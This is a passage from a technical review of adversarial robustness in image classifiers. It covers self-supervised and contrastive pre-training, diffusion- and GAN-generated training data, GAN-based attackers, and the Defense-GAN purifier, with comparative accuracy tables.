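The rotation loss raised robust accuracy by 5.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points. The robust gain grew as the perturbation limit in testing rose from 4/255 to 10/255. Running PGD for 100 steps did not change the robust figures, and SPSA, a gradient-free attack, did no better than PGD, so there is no obvious sign of gradient masking.

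The gain was much smaller over TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the classifier's outputs on a clean image and on its attacked version. Adding rotations to TRADES raised robust accuracy by 1.22 points, to 7.79 points above plain adversarial training. TRADES alone therefore reached about 51.4%, slightly more than plain adversarial training with rotations. On these figures, someone choosing between a better adversarial loss and a pretext task would do at least as well with the better loss, although the two can be combined.

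Hendrycks and colleagues also added the rotation loss to ordinary training, without adversarial examples. Accuracy on images with fog, blur, noise and other common corruptions rose from 72.3% to 76.9%. Adding rotated images to the training data without training the network to predict the angle lowered it to 63.7%, so the prediction task itself helped. But these corruptions aren't chosen to exploit the classifier's weak points, as an attacker's changes are, and the paper doesn't report this version's accuracy under attack.

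Later papers supplied the missing measurements. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, trained an encoder on rotation prediction and fine-tuned it, using no adversarial examples in either stage. The classifier's accuracy was 95.45% on clean images and 0.00% under PGD attack. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, attacked a linear classifier built on SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, and it classified only 0.63% of the attacked images correctly. These results give little support to the hope that content-based features would resist small pixel changes by themselves. The robustness came from adversarial training, and the pretext task could at best increase it.

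### Which loss the attack should maximise

*On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon, 2021) compared the options directly on a different network, ResNet-18. Each training batch had a rotated copy for the pretext task. The variants differed in which loss the attack maximised and whether it also altered the rotated copy. All were trained on perturbations of up to 8/255, and the table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20-step PGD at three perturbation budgets.

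| Images for the rotation loss | Loss the attack maximises | Clean | 3/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Classification | 85.46% | 72.09% | 44.69% | 34.60% |
| Clean | Classification | 86.59% | 73.69% | 44.51% | 33.89% |
| Attacked | Classification | 86.24% | 74.06% | 45.77% | 35.54% |
| Attacked | Classification and rotation | 84.61% | 73.33% | 48.11% | 38.76% |

With clean rotated images, the pretext task helped against small perturbations and slightly hurt against large ones. Testing this version only at 3/255 would show an improvement that disappears at the training budget. In experiments with ℓ2 attacks, a larger λ increased the loss of accuracy at large budgets. Attacking both heads gave the largest gain at 8/255 (3.4 points) but lowered clean accuracy by 0.85 points. Kucer and his co-authors compare this to training against several different attackers at once.

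Training against attacks made with the pretext loss alone produced a defence that was "much worse" than plain adversarial training, though the paper gives no number. The paper's explanation is that, as in the linear example, the classifier trains against different perturbations from the ones it will face.

The two studies differ on whether attacking the rotation head matters. Hendrycks and his co-authors found that their model performed similarly when retrained with an attack on the classification head only. Kucer and colleagues found that the same choice made a difference of 2.3 points. Hendrycks's group predicted all four rotations of every image, while Kucer's group drew one at random, but neither group isolated the cause of the disagreement. Attacking both losses was at least as good in both studies at the full budget, so it is the safer choice where computing time allows.

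Kucer's plain adversarial training scored 44.69% in one comparison and 44.01% in another, presumably because of retraining. A one-point gain is therefore hard to distinguish from chance, but a gain of 3.4 points is clearly larger than this variation. Replacing rotations with a jigsaw task gave 47.57%, so the benefit is not specific to rotation.

### Pre-training, then fine-tuning

An encoder that has learned to resist attacks on a pretext task might need less adversarial training later. Chen, Liu and their co-authors tested this with three tasks: rotation, jigsaw, and Selfie, which hides patches of an image and trains the network to pick the missing patch from several candidates. During adversarial pre-training, the attack maximised the pretext loss. They then fine-tuned either the whole network or only the later layers, keeping the pre-trained ones fixed. The next table gives robust accuracy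 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adversarial, whole network | 47.22% | 47.22% | 47.22% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial, whole network | 50.42% | 50.95% | 50.94% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, whole network | 51.05% | 50.40% | 49.61% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, later layers only | 37.65% | 45.10% | 32.59% |
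| Adversarial | Ordinary, later layers only | 6.30% | 18.22% | 2.68% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary, whole network | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The paper's main result is a gain of 3.83 points from adversarial pre-training with Selfie. Ordinary pre-training with the same task gained 3.20 points, and for rotation and jigsaw it did better than adversarial pre-training. Pre-training evidently helped, but there is little sign that the attacks during pre-training did. The attacks that mattered were those on the classification loss during fine-tuning.

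Fine-tuning the whole network without attacks removed all the measured robustness (bottom row of the table), although it raised clean accuracy to between 93% and 95%. Someone who downloads a robust encoder and fine-tunes it in the usual way should not assume any of its robustness is left.

Pre-training also shortened fine-tuning, from 99 epochs (passes through the training data) to between 45 and 60. These figures exclude the time spent on pre-training, so the method saves time overall only when several classifiers share one encoder. Chen, Liu and colleagues got their best result, 54.64%, by averaging three fine-tuned models, one for each task. The fair baseline for that figure would be an average of three adversarially trained models without pre-training, since three networks take three times as much computation at prediction as one.

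Kucer's group got no further gain from combining the two designs. Adversarial pre-training with the extra rotation loss reached 47.37% at best, compared with 48.11% for the extra loss alone.

### Contrastive versions

In contrastive learning, an attacker without labels can try to make the encoder represent a positive pair, two versions of the same image, less similarly. Kim, Tack and Hwang's RoCL method runs PGD on one version to raise the contrastive loss. This moves the version's representation away from its partner's and closer to those of other images. RoCL then trains the encoder to represent the attacked version and both clean versions similarly.

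A linear classifier on RoCL's features kept 40.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255, and increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered this only to 39.74%. Supervised adversarial training of the same ResNet-18 gave 44.50%. Training RoCL's linear layer on attacked, labelled images raised its accuracy to 47.69%. On a larger network, however, this version reached 45.33%, compared with 46.76% for supervised training.

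Kim and colleagues also report that RoCL resists ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks much better than supervised adversarial training, although both had trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, RoCL's accuracy was 63.8%, compared with 59.3% for the supervised model. These tests look weak, because doubling the ℓ2 budget from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered the supervised model's accuracy by 13.0 points and RoCL's by only 2.6, and a network with no defence kept 13.0% accuracy at the larger budget. RoCL's advantage may be real, but a stronger attack is needed to confirm it.

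Later methods changed where the attacked version enters the loss. In *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared attacking both versions of the image, attacking only one, and adding the losses from a clean pair and an attacked pair. Using both pairs worked best. Clean and attacked images produce features with different averages and spreads, so their method, ACL, normalises the two kinds separately and at test time uses the settings for attacked images.

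Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, objected that earlier methods attacked crops, while a real attacker alters the whole image. Their method, AdvCL, keeps the two clean crops and adds the whole image under attack, plus a version containing only the image's fine detail (its high-frequency part). AdvCL also groups the images into clusters and trains the encoder to predict the cluster, because contrastive training separates individual images rather than classes. With ordinary training of a linear layer, it improved on earlier self-supervised methods by 3.44 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. However, the clusters came from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so AdvCL benefited from far more images than the earlier methods.

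Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, traced much of the remaining gap to the cropping and recolouring. Contrastive learning needs strong alterations, or the task is too easy to teach useful features. But these alterations make training images differ from test images, so robustness learned on the former carries over poorly to the latter. By one statistical measure, the difference between training and test images was six times as large as in supervised adversarial training. Some crops from different classes became identical, for example when both were entirely black.

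Their method, DynACL, therefore starts with strong alterations and weakens them during training. With T epochs in total and a reduction every K epochs, the strength at epoch t is

s(t) = 1 − ⌊t/K⌋ × K/T,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 1,000 epochs and K = 100, the strength falls by 0.1 every 100 epochs. The weight of the attacked pair rises as the strength falls. An extended version, DynACL++, then clusters the images by their clean features and uses the clusters as stand-in labels for a short round of adversarial training. The following results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

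| Training | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.2% |
| ACL, strong alterations throughout | 37.6% |
| ACL, medium alterations throughout | 41.8% |
| DynACL++ | 46.5% |

Luo and colleagues describe this as the first self-supervised method to outperform plain supervised adversarial training. The difference is about 0.2 points, well within the sampling error of a 10,000-image test, so the two are best treated as equal. The comparison also uses the basic 2017 supervised method rather than one of its stronger successors. Still, matching that method without using class labels to train the encoder is a considerable advance on ACL, which was more than 8 points behind.

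### A nearest-neighbour classifier

The 2019 paper *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training* by Chen, Zhou and colleagues makes the stronger claim that self-supervised features resist attacks even without adversarial training. Its classifier compares the features of a new image with those of all training images and takes a vote among the 75 nearest. With perturbations limited to 0.03, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.9% for self-supervised features and 18.7% for supervised features. With a limit of 0.06, the figures were 27.7% and 15.4%.

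These percentages cover only 1,000 images that the classifier got right before the attack. The self-supervised version had a clean accuracy of 84.64%, so the 51.9% corresponds to about 44% of all test images.

The attack was adaptive. It had full access to the network and was designed to move the features that determine the vote towards those of 300 training images from another class. However, it took only 10 steps at the small budget and 20 at the large one, and the paper reports no restarts or longer runs, which makes the test less convincing. The objective also matched the classifier only loosely. Minimising the summed squared distance to 300 points moves the features towards the average of those points, where the 75 nearest neighbours need not belong to the wrong class. Attacking a smooth approximation of the vote would be a better test.

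The results for supervised features suggest that the attack was too weak. Ordinary supervised classifiers usually drop to about 0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, yet this one kept 18.7% at a similar budget, and doubling the budget lowered that by only 3.3 points. The nearest-neighbour vote might explain part of the difference, but such a small effect from doubling the budget is a common sign of a failing attack. A slower attack that searched for the smallest change causing an error needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.67 with self-supervised features and 0.38 with supervised ones. The self-supervised features may therefore be harder to attack, but 51.9% is probably well above their true robust accuracy.

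### Few labels and many labels

Self-supervision should matter most where labels are scarce, and Jiang and his co-authors tested this by hiding most of the CIFAR-10 labels. They pre-trained an encoder with ACL on all the images, trained it on the labelled ones, and used it to predict labels for the rest. They then ran adversarial training on all the images, starting again from the pre-trained encoder. They compared this method with UAT++, which also uses the unlabelled images but has no pre-training, at 10% and 1% of labels, and with TRADES when all labels were available.

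| Labels | Clean, without ACL | Clean, with ACL | Robust, without ACL | Robust, with ACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.90% | 82.19% | 49.36% | 52.82% |
| 10% | 70.79% | 76.66% | 50.43% | 51.09% |
| 1% | 41.88% | 75.66% | 30.46% | 50.67% |

With 1% of the labels, about 500 images, pre-training added 20 points of robust accuracy. Most of this gain came from better classification of clean images. Without pre-training, the model classified only 41.88% of clean images correctly, which caps its robust accuracy. Under attack, 73% of those correct answers stayed correct, compared with 67% for the pre-trained model. Pre-training helped mainly by making the guessed labels used in adversarial training more accurate.

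With 10% of the labels, robust accuracy rose by 0.66 points, less than with all labels, but the two rows are hard to compare because their baselines differ. All of these figures come from PGD attacks and would probably be lower under AutoAttack.

When many labels are available, the gain from a pretext task depends on the baseline. The better designs gained 3 to 6 points over plain adversarial training. On a larger network trained with TRADES, Jiang and colleagues found a gain of 1.26 points, close to the 1.22 that Hendrycks's group found for rotations. Someone with a full set of labels and a strong adversarial training recipe can expect to gain about one point.

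Chen, Zhou and their co-authors found a similar pattern in a 2019 study. Their label-free adversarial training did worse than supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where every training image has a label. It gave a better balance of clean and robust accuracy, especially at the small budget, on STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled training images. The same doubts about the attack apply.

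The unlabelled images must also suit the task. In Jiang's experiment, they came from the same collection as the test images. When Kim's group trained RoCL on CIFAR-100 and reused the encoder for CIFAR-10, which has different classes, robust accuracy was 18.62%. Even with suitable images, Chen, Liu and their co-authors gained only 0.97 points when they increased their pre-training set from 30,000 images to 150,000.

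### Large pre-trained encoders

Most builders now use a large public encoder instead of training one from scratch. Examples are DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, and CLIP, which was trained with a contrastive loss to match images to their captions. The captions are a form of human supervision, so results for CLIP are only indirect evidence about encoders like DINOv2.

In their standard form, these encoders offer little protection. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP had a robust accuracy of 0.0% on every dataset in its comparison, despite clean accuracies of up to 94.0%. CLIP was tested on zero-shot classification, in which it compares an image with the class names without any training on the task.

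The weakness carries over to systems built on the encoder. LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images, uses CLIP to process them. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), LLaVA's average captioning score fell from 100.3 on clean images to 9.6 at a budget of 4/255 and 5.1 at 8/255. With FARE, an adversarially fine-tuned version of CLIP, the score started lower, at 87.6, but was still 55.0 at 4/255 and 39.0 at 8/255. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also reports that LLaVA with the original CLIP almost completely fails at 8/255. The paper's own fine-tuning method scored 1.8 points higher than FARE in captioning and 1.4 points higher in question answering. The robustness still comes from adversarial training, as it did for small networks in 2019, and this training still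 lowers performance on clean images.

Public encoders also make attacks easier. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) describes attacks that need only the encoder and no knowledge of the task it is later used for. A builder who adds a private classifier to a public encoder should therefore assume that the attacker has most of the system's weights.

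Retraining the encoder is not always practical. *Dithering Defense* (2026) gives the example of PaliGemma, which combines a language model with a fixed image encoder, so adversarial training of the encoder would mean retraining the whole system. A less demanding option is to train only a small set of added inputs, called prompts, and leave the encoder's weights unchanged. The 2026 study of prompting reports 68.93% accuracy on a dataset of pet photographs at 4/255, after training on 16 images per class with two-step attacks at 1/255. It tested only with the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack, both of which rely on gradients. Because the training attacks were a quarter of the size of the test attacks, a builder would need results from Square Attack and a longer adaptive attack before relying on that figure.

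## Adding GAN images and GAN attackers to training

A GAN can supply extra images for adversarial training or generate the perturbations in place of PGD. Extra images from diffusion models have raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than any pretext task has, but GAN images have added much less. The evidence for training against GAN-generated perturbations is far weaker than the evidence for adding generated images.

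### Why robustness takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD attacks. The network classified nearly every training image correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to generalise to new images. To find out whether a shortage of data could cause this, they analysed a problem simple enough for proofs.

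In their Gaussian model, an input is a list of d numbers and belongs to class +1 or −1 with equal probability. The inputs of class +1 scatter around a centre θ and those of class −1 around −θ, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every number. The centre has length √d, so its entries are about 1 in size, and σ can be as large as a constant times the fourth root of d. A simple learner multiplies each training example by its label and averages the results,

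w = (1/n) × sum over i = 1, …, n of yᵢxᵢ,

and then classifies a new input x by the sign of w·x.

In an example with d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, every entry of θ is 1 or −1 and σ is the fourth root of d, about 7.4. The learner can infer almost nothing about the class from one number, but a lot from all 3,072 together. After a single training example, the classifier gets about 16% of new inputs wrong. If an attacker can change each number by up to 0.25, an eighth of the distance between the two centres, the error rate rises to about 69%, which is worse than guessing. This happens because the weights learned from one example are mostly noise, and the attacker gains ε times the absolute value of every weight, including the noise. Averaging more examples reduces the noise. With ten examples, the error rate is 0.2% on clean inputs but still 8% under attack. It takes about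 thirty examples to reduce the error under attack to 0.2%.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can avoid this gap when d is large. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, restate the result with explicit constants. Suppose one example is enough to do clearly better than guessing on clean inputs. Averaging then needs at most 4ε²√d examples to bring the error under attack below 0.1%. With fewer than ε²√d / (8 log d) examples, every algorithm does about as badly as random guessing. For d = 10 billion and ε = 0.25, these bounds are 25,000 and 34 examples. For d = 3,072, the lower bound is 0.05 examples, so it rules out nothing. The theorem shows how the need for data grows (roughly tenfold when d grows a hundredfold), but not how many examples CIFAR-10 requires.

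The gap also depends on the kind of data. In a second model of the data, every number is either +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each number to the nearer value removes any small perturbation, so one example is again enough. MNIST is close to this case because its pixels are nearly all black or white, so a defence that works on MNIST may not work on photographs.

### Pseudo-labels for unlabelled images

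Carmon and colleagues observed that robustness mostly requires a classifier to give the same answer for an image and slightly altered versions of it, which can be checked without knowing the right answer. Their method, robust self-training, first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images. That classifier then guesses a label (a pseudo-label) for every unlabelled image, and a new network goes through adversarial training on both sets. The first classifier isn't robust, but it doesn't need to be because it only labels clean images.

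In the Gaussian model, this means that robust learning needs only as many labels as ordinary learning, plus unlabelled examples. In the bound for averaging, the learner needs at most 72 times as many unlabelled examples as labelled ones. Irrelevant examples increase the number needed. If only half of the unlabelled examples belong to either class, the learner needs twice as many relevant ones, and so four times as many unlabelled examples in total.

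For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 itself comes.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, best attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, labelled images only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training, with 500,000 extra images | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training, with the same extra images | 96.4% | 0% |

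Training on extra data without attacks gave excellent clean accuracy but no robustness. The gain from robust self-training also persisted in later tests. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) reports accuracy under AutoAttack of 59.5% for robust self-training and 53.1% for TRADES.

Carmon and colleagues compared pseudo-labels with real ones on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Adding 531,000 images without their labels raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and using the true labels added at most one more point, so nearly all the benefit came from the images. Suitable images are hard to find, and the curators of the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive pictures.

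### The recipe for generated images

A generator can replace the missing collection. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, for the generator as well as for the classifier. With the filtering that later work added, the recipe is:

1. Train a generator and an ordinary classifier on the original training set.
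2. Sample a large number of images from the generator, typically a million or more.
3. Label each image with the ordinary classifier. A generator that takes the class as an input makes this step unnecessary.
4. Discard the worst images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, sampled five million, scored each with an ordinary classifier and kept the top 20% in every class.
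5. Run adversarial training on batches that mix original and generated images in a fixed proportion.

With α for the weight of the original images, the training loss is

α × loss on attacked original images + (1 − α) × loss on attacked generated images.

Wang and colleagues made 30% of the training images original when they had a million generated images, and 20% when they had more. They still counted 50,000 images as one epoch, so at 30% an epoch has 15,000 original and 35,000 generated images and takes no longer than one without generated images.

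Generated images help even though the generator has seen only the images the classifier already has. Gowal and colleagues think they help by adding variety. Adversarial training goes over the same images so many times that the network starts to memorise them, and its robust accuracy on test images falls while the training loss is still improving (robust overfitting). Cropping and flipping produce images too close to the originals to prevent this. To test the idea, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and sampled a million images. These samples are little more than coloured blurs, but adding them raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. Ten baseline runs had a standard deviation of 0.39 points, so the gain is small but probably real.

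Generated images can help even when their pseudo-labels are fairly inaccurate. When Gowal's group labelled the images using a classifier with only 74% accuracy, a large network reached 59.8%, compared with 57.1% without generated images.

### GAN images and diffusion images

The choice of generator matters much more. Gowal and colleagues trained the same wide residual network with a million images from each of several generators and tuned the mixing proportion for each. All results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under AutoAttack and one further attack. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) is a standard measure of how closely generated images match real ones, and lower is better.

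| Source of extra images | Type | FID | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 54.44% | |
| Pixel Gaussian | Blurred noise | 117.62 | 55.37% | 0.93 |
| VDVAE | Variational autoencoder | 26.44 | 55.51% | 1.07 |
| BigGAN | GAN | 13.78 | 55.99% | 1.55 |
| StyleGAN2 | GAN | 2.57 | 58.17% | 3.73 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 3.15 | 60.73% | 6.29 |

BigGAN's images look much better than the blurry ones but added only 0.6 points more. StyleGAN2's images had the best FID but added much less than those from DDPM, an early diffusion model.

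Sehwag's group made the same comparison under AutoAttack on three datasets, using a leading GAN for each. The perturbation limit was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and the face photographs of CelebA, and 2/255 for a small version of ImageNet.

| Dataset | No generated images | GAN images | DDPM images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.1% | 52.5% | 60.6% |
| CelebA | 60.2% | 63.1% | 63.4% |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | 28.1% | 28.2% | 28.4% |

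On CIFAR-10 the GAN images didn't help, whereas Gowal's group had gained 3.73 points from StyleGAN2. The networks and the versions of StyleGAN differed, but the mixing proportion may explain more. Gowal and colleagues found that the best proportion varies between generators, so using one that suits diffusion images may mean adding too many GAN images. On faces the GAN did almost as well as the diffusion model. However, that comparison used plain adversarial training as its baseline, and with TRADES as the baseline the diffusion gain on CelebA fell from 3.2 points to 1.5. On ImageNet neither source made a worthwhile difference, perhaps because ImageNet already has more than a million real images.

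Lack of variety probably accounts for much of the GANs' disadvantage. Gowal and colleagues took equal numbers of generated, training and test images and found each generated image's nearest neighbour among all of them. For an ideal generator, a third of the neighbours would be other generated images. The share was 42% for DDPM, 45% for StyleGAN2 and 70% for BigGAN, which is what partial mode collapse would produce. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) provides further support, since only DDPM's images prevented robust overfitting among the three generators it compared.

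Sehwag and colleagues also proved a bound on how much robustness a classifier can lose between generated and real images. Average robustness here is the average distance from an image to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. It can differ between the generated and real collections by at most the distance between them, meaning the average distance one would have to move the images of each class to turn one collection into the other. If average robustness is 1.0 on generated images and the collections are 0.3 apart, it is at least 0.7 on real images.

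That distance is hard to compute, so they estimate it with a discriminator. They train a network to tell real from generated images while an attacker alters both kinds, and repeat this with larger and larger attack budgets. The network's accuracy starts near 100% and falls towards 50%, and the faster it falls, the closer the two sets of images are. The score, called ARC, is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line. It was 0.06 for DDPM and 0.32 for StyleGAN. Ranking seven generators by ARC, but not by FID, gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the robust accuracy of a classifier trained only on their images. This is a small test on one dataset, but it suggests why realistic images are not enough. Without an attacker, even a four-layer network could separate every generator's images from real ones almost perfectly, so its accuracy could not show which generator was closest.

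### The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

Since 2021, the highest scores for adversarial training have come from better diffusion models, more images and longer training. All results in the next table use wide residual networks and a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result without extra data (2020) | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
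| Gowal and colleagues (2021) | 100 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Wang and colleagues replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM, and changed little else. With a million images and the same network, batch size and number of epochs, robust accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 63.7% for an earlier recipe that used DDPM. The better generator therefore added about 2 points, although the two recipes may differ in other details. Using fifty times as many images and training five times as long added another 5 points.

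The 73.71% comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained hundreds of networks and fitted a formula for the loss,

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and B and E fall as the generated images improve. The formula showed that earlier networks were too large for the amount of data they trained on. With the same computation as Wang's best run, a network with 79 million weights in place of 267 million reached 71.6%, and it is also over three times cheaper to run. A builder with a limited budget will probably find this more useful than the record itself.

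The formula also implies that robust accuracy would level off at around 90% even with unlimited perfect images, and that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record run used. Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. With GPT-4's answers as a further vote, the team classed 727 as invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. Excluding these images raises the network's score to 79.5%, but three colleagues are a small panel, and anyone who wanted to use the corrected figure would need a larger one.

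*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, February 2026) still described Wang's recipe as the state of the art and built on it. A new defence should be compared with 73.71%, or with any higher entry since added to RobustBench, the public leaderboard for AutoAttack results. RobustBench leaves out defences that rely on randomness or optimisation at prediction time, so it can't show how purifiers compare.

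Huang and colleagues use the diffusion model's features as well as its images. Removing noise is a pretext task, so the model's inner layers can serve as an encoder. During adversarial training, they add a loss that pulls the classifier's features for an attacked image towards the frozen diffusion model's features for the same image. They report that this improves robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, on top of the gain from generated images. The diffusion features could not replace adversarial training. A simple classifier built on them resisted very small perturbations better than an ordinary network did, but it resisted larger ones much less well than an adversarially trained network.

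### Generators as attackers

Ten PGD steps need ten gradient computations for every batch. A network trained to produce perturbations needs only one forward pass. In this design the generator G receives an image and returns a perturbation within the budget, and training solves

minimise over θ, maximise over G: average of L(θ, x + G(x), y).

A perturbation generator can be trained together with the classifier, which takes the place of the GAN's discriminator. The images need class labels. Generative Adversarial Trainer is an early example, and the 2019 paper *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* also trains the two together.

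This saving can make the attack weaker. PGD searches for a new perturbation for every image, while G has to handle all images with one set of weights. The average loss that G achieves can never exceed the average of the true worst cases, and it will usually be lower. In the linear digit classifier example, the attack with the right sign on every pixel moved the score from +2 to −1.92. If all the classifier's weights are equally large, a generator that has the right sign on three quarters of the pixels lowers the score by only 1.96, to +0.04, and the classifier still gets the digit right. Training and testing against this generator would make the classifier look robust even though PGD breaks it easily.

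In a linear model, a generator could learn the signs perfectly because they are the same for every image of a class, but in a deep network the worst direction changes from image to image. Mode collapse can also limit the generator to a few kinds of perturbation, which the classifier learns to recognise. Networks trained on FGSM failed against PGD for a similar reason. *A Direct Approach* claims results on a par with PGD training against black-box attacks, which are a weaker test than a gradient attack with full access to the network.

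A different design, used in Rob-GAN, keeps the usual GAN but trains its discriminator on attacked images. The discriminator has a second output that predicts the class, and this output becomes the classifier. If PGD supplies the attacks, they are as strong as those in standard PGD adversarial training, and the method amounts to adversarial training with added images from a GAN that is still being trained.

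Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *HAD-GAN*, also place the classifier inside the discriminator but use no attacked images. They start from the finding that image networks rely heavily on texture, whereas people rely on shape. They repaint each training image with the texture of a randomly chosen painting by rescaling the image's features, channel by channel, to the mean and standard deviation of the painting's features. The discriminator learns to classify the repainted images and to tell them from the generator's output, in the hope that only the shape is left to learn from.

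Yu and colleagues include PGD among their attacks and claim better results than adversarial training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The claim needs an independent test before anyone relies on it, because Carmon's ordinary self-training also used a large supply of varied images and no attacks, and PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. The test would take little effort, since AutoAttack can run directly on the finished classifier, which doesn't use the generator or the repainting at prediction time.

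## Cleaning inputs with a GAN

A GAN purifier runs a generator on every incoming image after a classifier is deployed, whereas generated training images and perturbation generators are used before deployment. By 2019, adaptive attacks had defeated the two best-known purifiers, APE-GAN (2017) and Defense-GAN (2018).

### The manifold argument

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. Almost every such list looks like static, and natural images fill only a thin region of the space of possible lists, called the data manifold. A classifier learns from images in that region, so training does little to constrain its answers elsewhere. *Fortified Networks* (2018) traces generative defences to the observation that adversarial inputs often lie off the manifold, where deep networks may generalise badly.

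A defender can use a trained generator to approximate the manifold of natural images. The generator turns k random numbers into an image (k is often around 100), so the images it can produce, called its range, form a surface with at most k dimensions. If natural images lie close to this surface and adversarial changes point away from it, replacing an input with the nearest image on the surface should undo the change and keep the content.

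In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) clean an input by replacing it with the nearest image a GAN can generate. In theory, with large enough networks and training that converges, the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one shrinks to zero, so clean images should pass almost unaltered. The theory doesn't show that the replacement also removes an adversarial change, so they could only test that hypothesis by experiment.

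### Defense-GAN

The generator comes from a Wasserstein GAN, a variant whose discriminator returns an unlimited score instead of a probability, which makes training more stable. It trains on the classifier's own training images without their labels. At prediction time, the purifier does the following for each input x:

1. It draws ten random starting values of z.
2. From each one it takes 200 gradient steps on z to reduce the squared distance ‖G(z) − x‖².
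3. It keeps the z with the smallest distance and gives G(z) to the classifier in place of x.

The restarts matter because the search often gets stuck on the wrong image. With 100 steps and one starting point, accuracy on clean MNIST digits was 70.4%. Ten starting points raised it to 98.1%.

The number of steps is harder to choose. On clean digits, accuracy rose steadily from 92.7% with 25 steps to 99.6% with 1,600. On digits attacked with FGSM, it rose from 79.6% to 93.3% at 400 steps, then fell to 90.8% at 1,600, because a long search also reproduces part of the adversarial change. The generator can only reproduce changes that lie in its range, so this result is a problem for the manifold argument.

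The main results are for attacks with full access to the system, and cover MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and gender recognition in CelebA face photographs. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small ℓ2 change that causes an error, with no fixed limit on its size. All figures below are for one of the four classifiers tested.

| Data | Attack | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, Defense-GAN |
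|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 99.7% | 21.7% | 98.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 99.7% | 14.1% | 98.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 93.4% | 10.2% | 87.9% |
| CelebA | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 96.5% | 8.7% | 92.6% |
| CelebA | Carlini-Wagner | 96.5% | 4.6% | 82.1% |

The paper's other results give reason to doubt these figures. Samangouei and colleagues also prepared FGSM images on substitute models, without access to the defended system. Those images reduced the same classifier's accuracy to between 91% and 93% on MNIST, and on Fashion-MNIST to 59% with one substitute and 48% with another. An attack that does better without access than with it is a sign of gradient masking. Samangouei and colleagues list the difficulty of computing gradients through 200 search steps as an advantage of the design. Athalye and colleagues saw another sign of masking in the Carlini-Wagner attack's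 frequent failures, since nothing limited the size of its changes.

### APE-GAN

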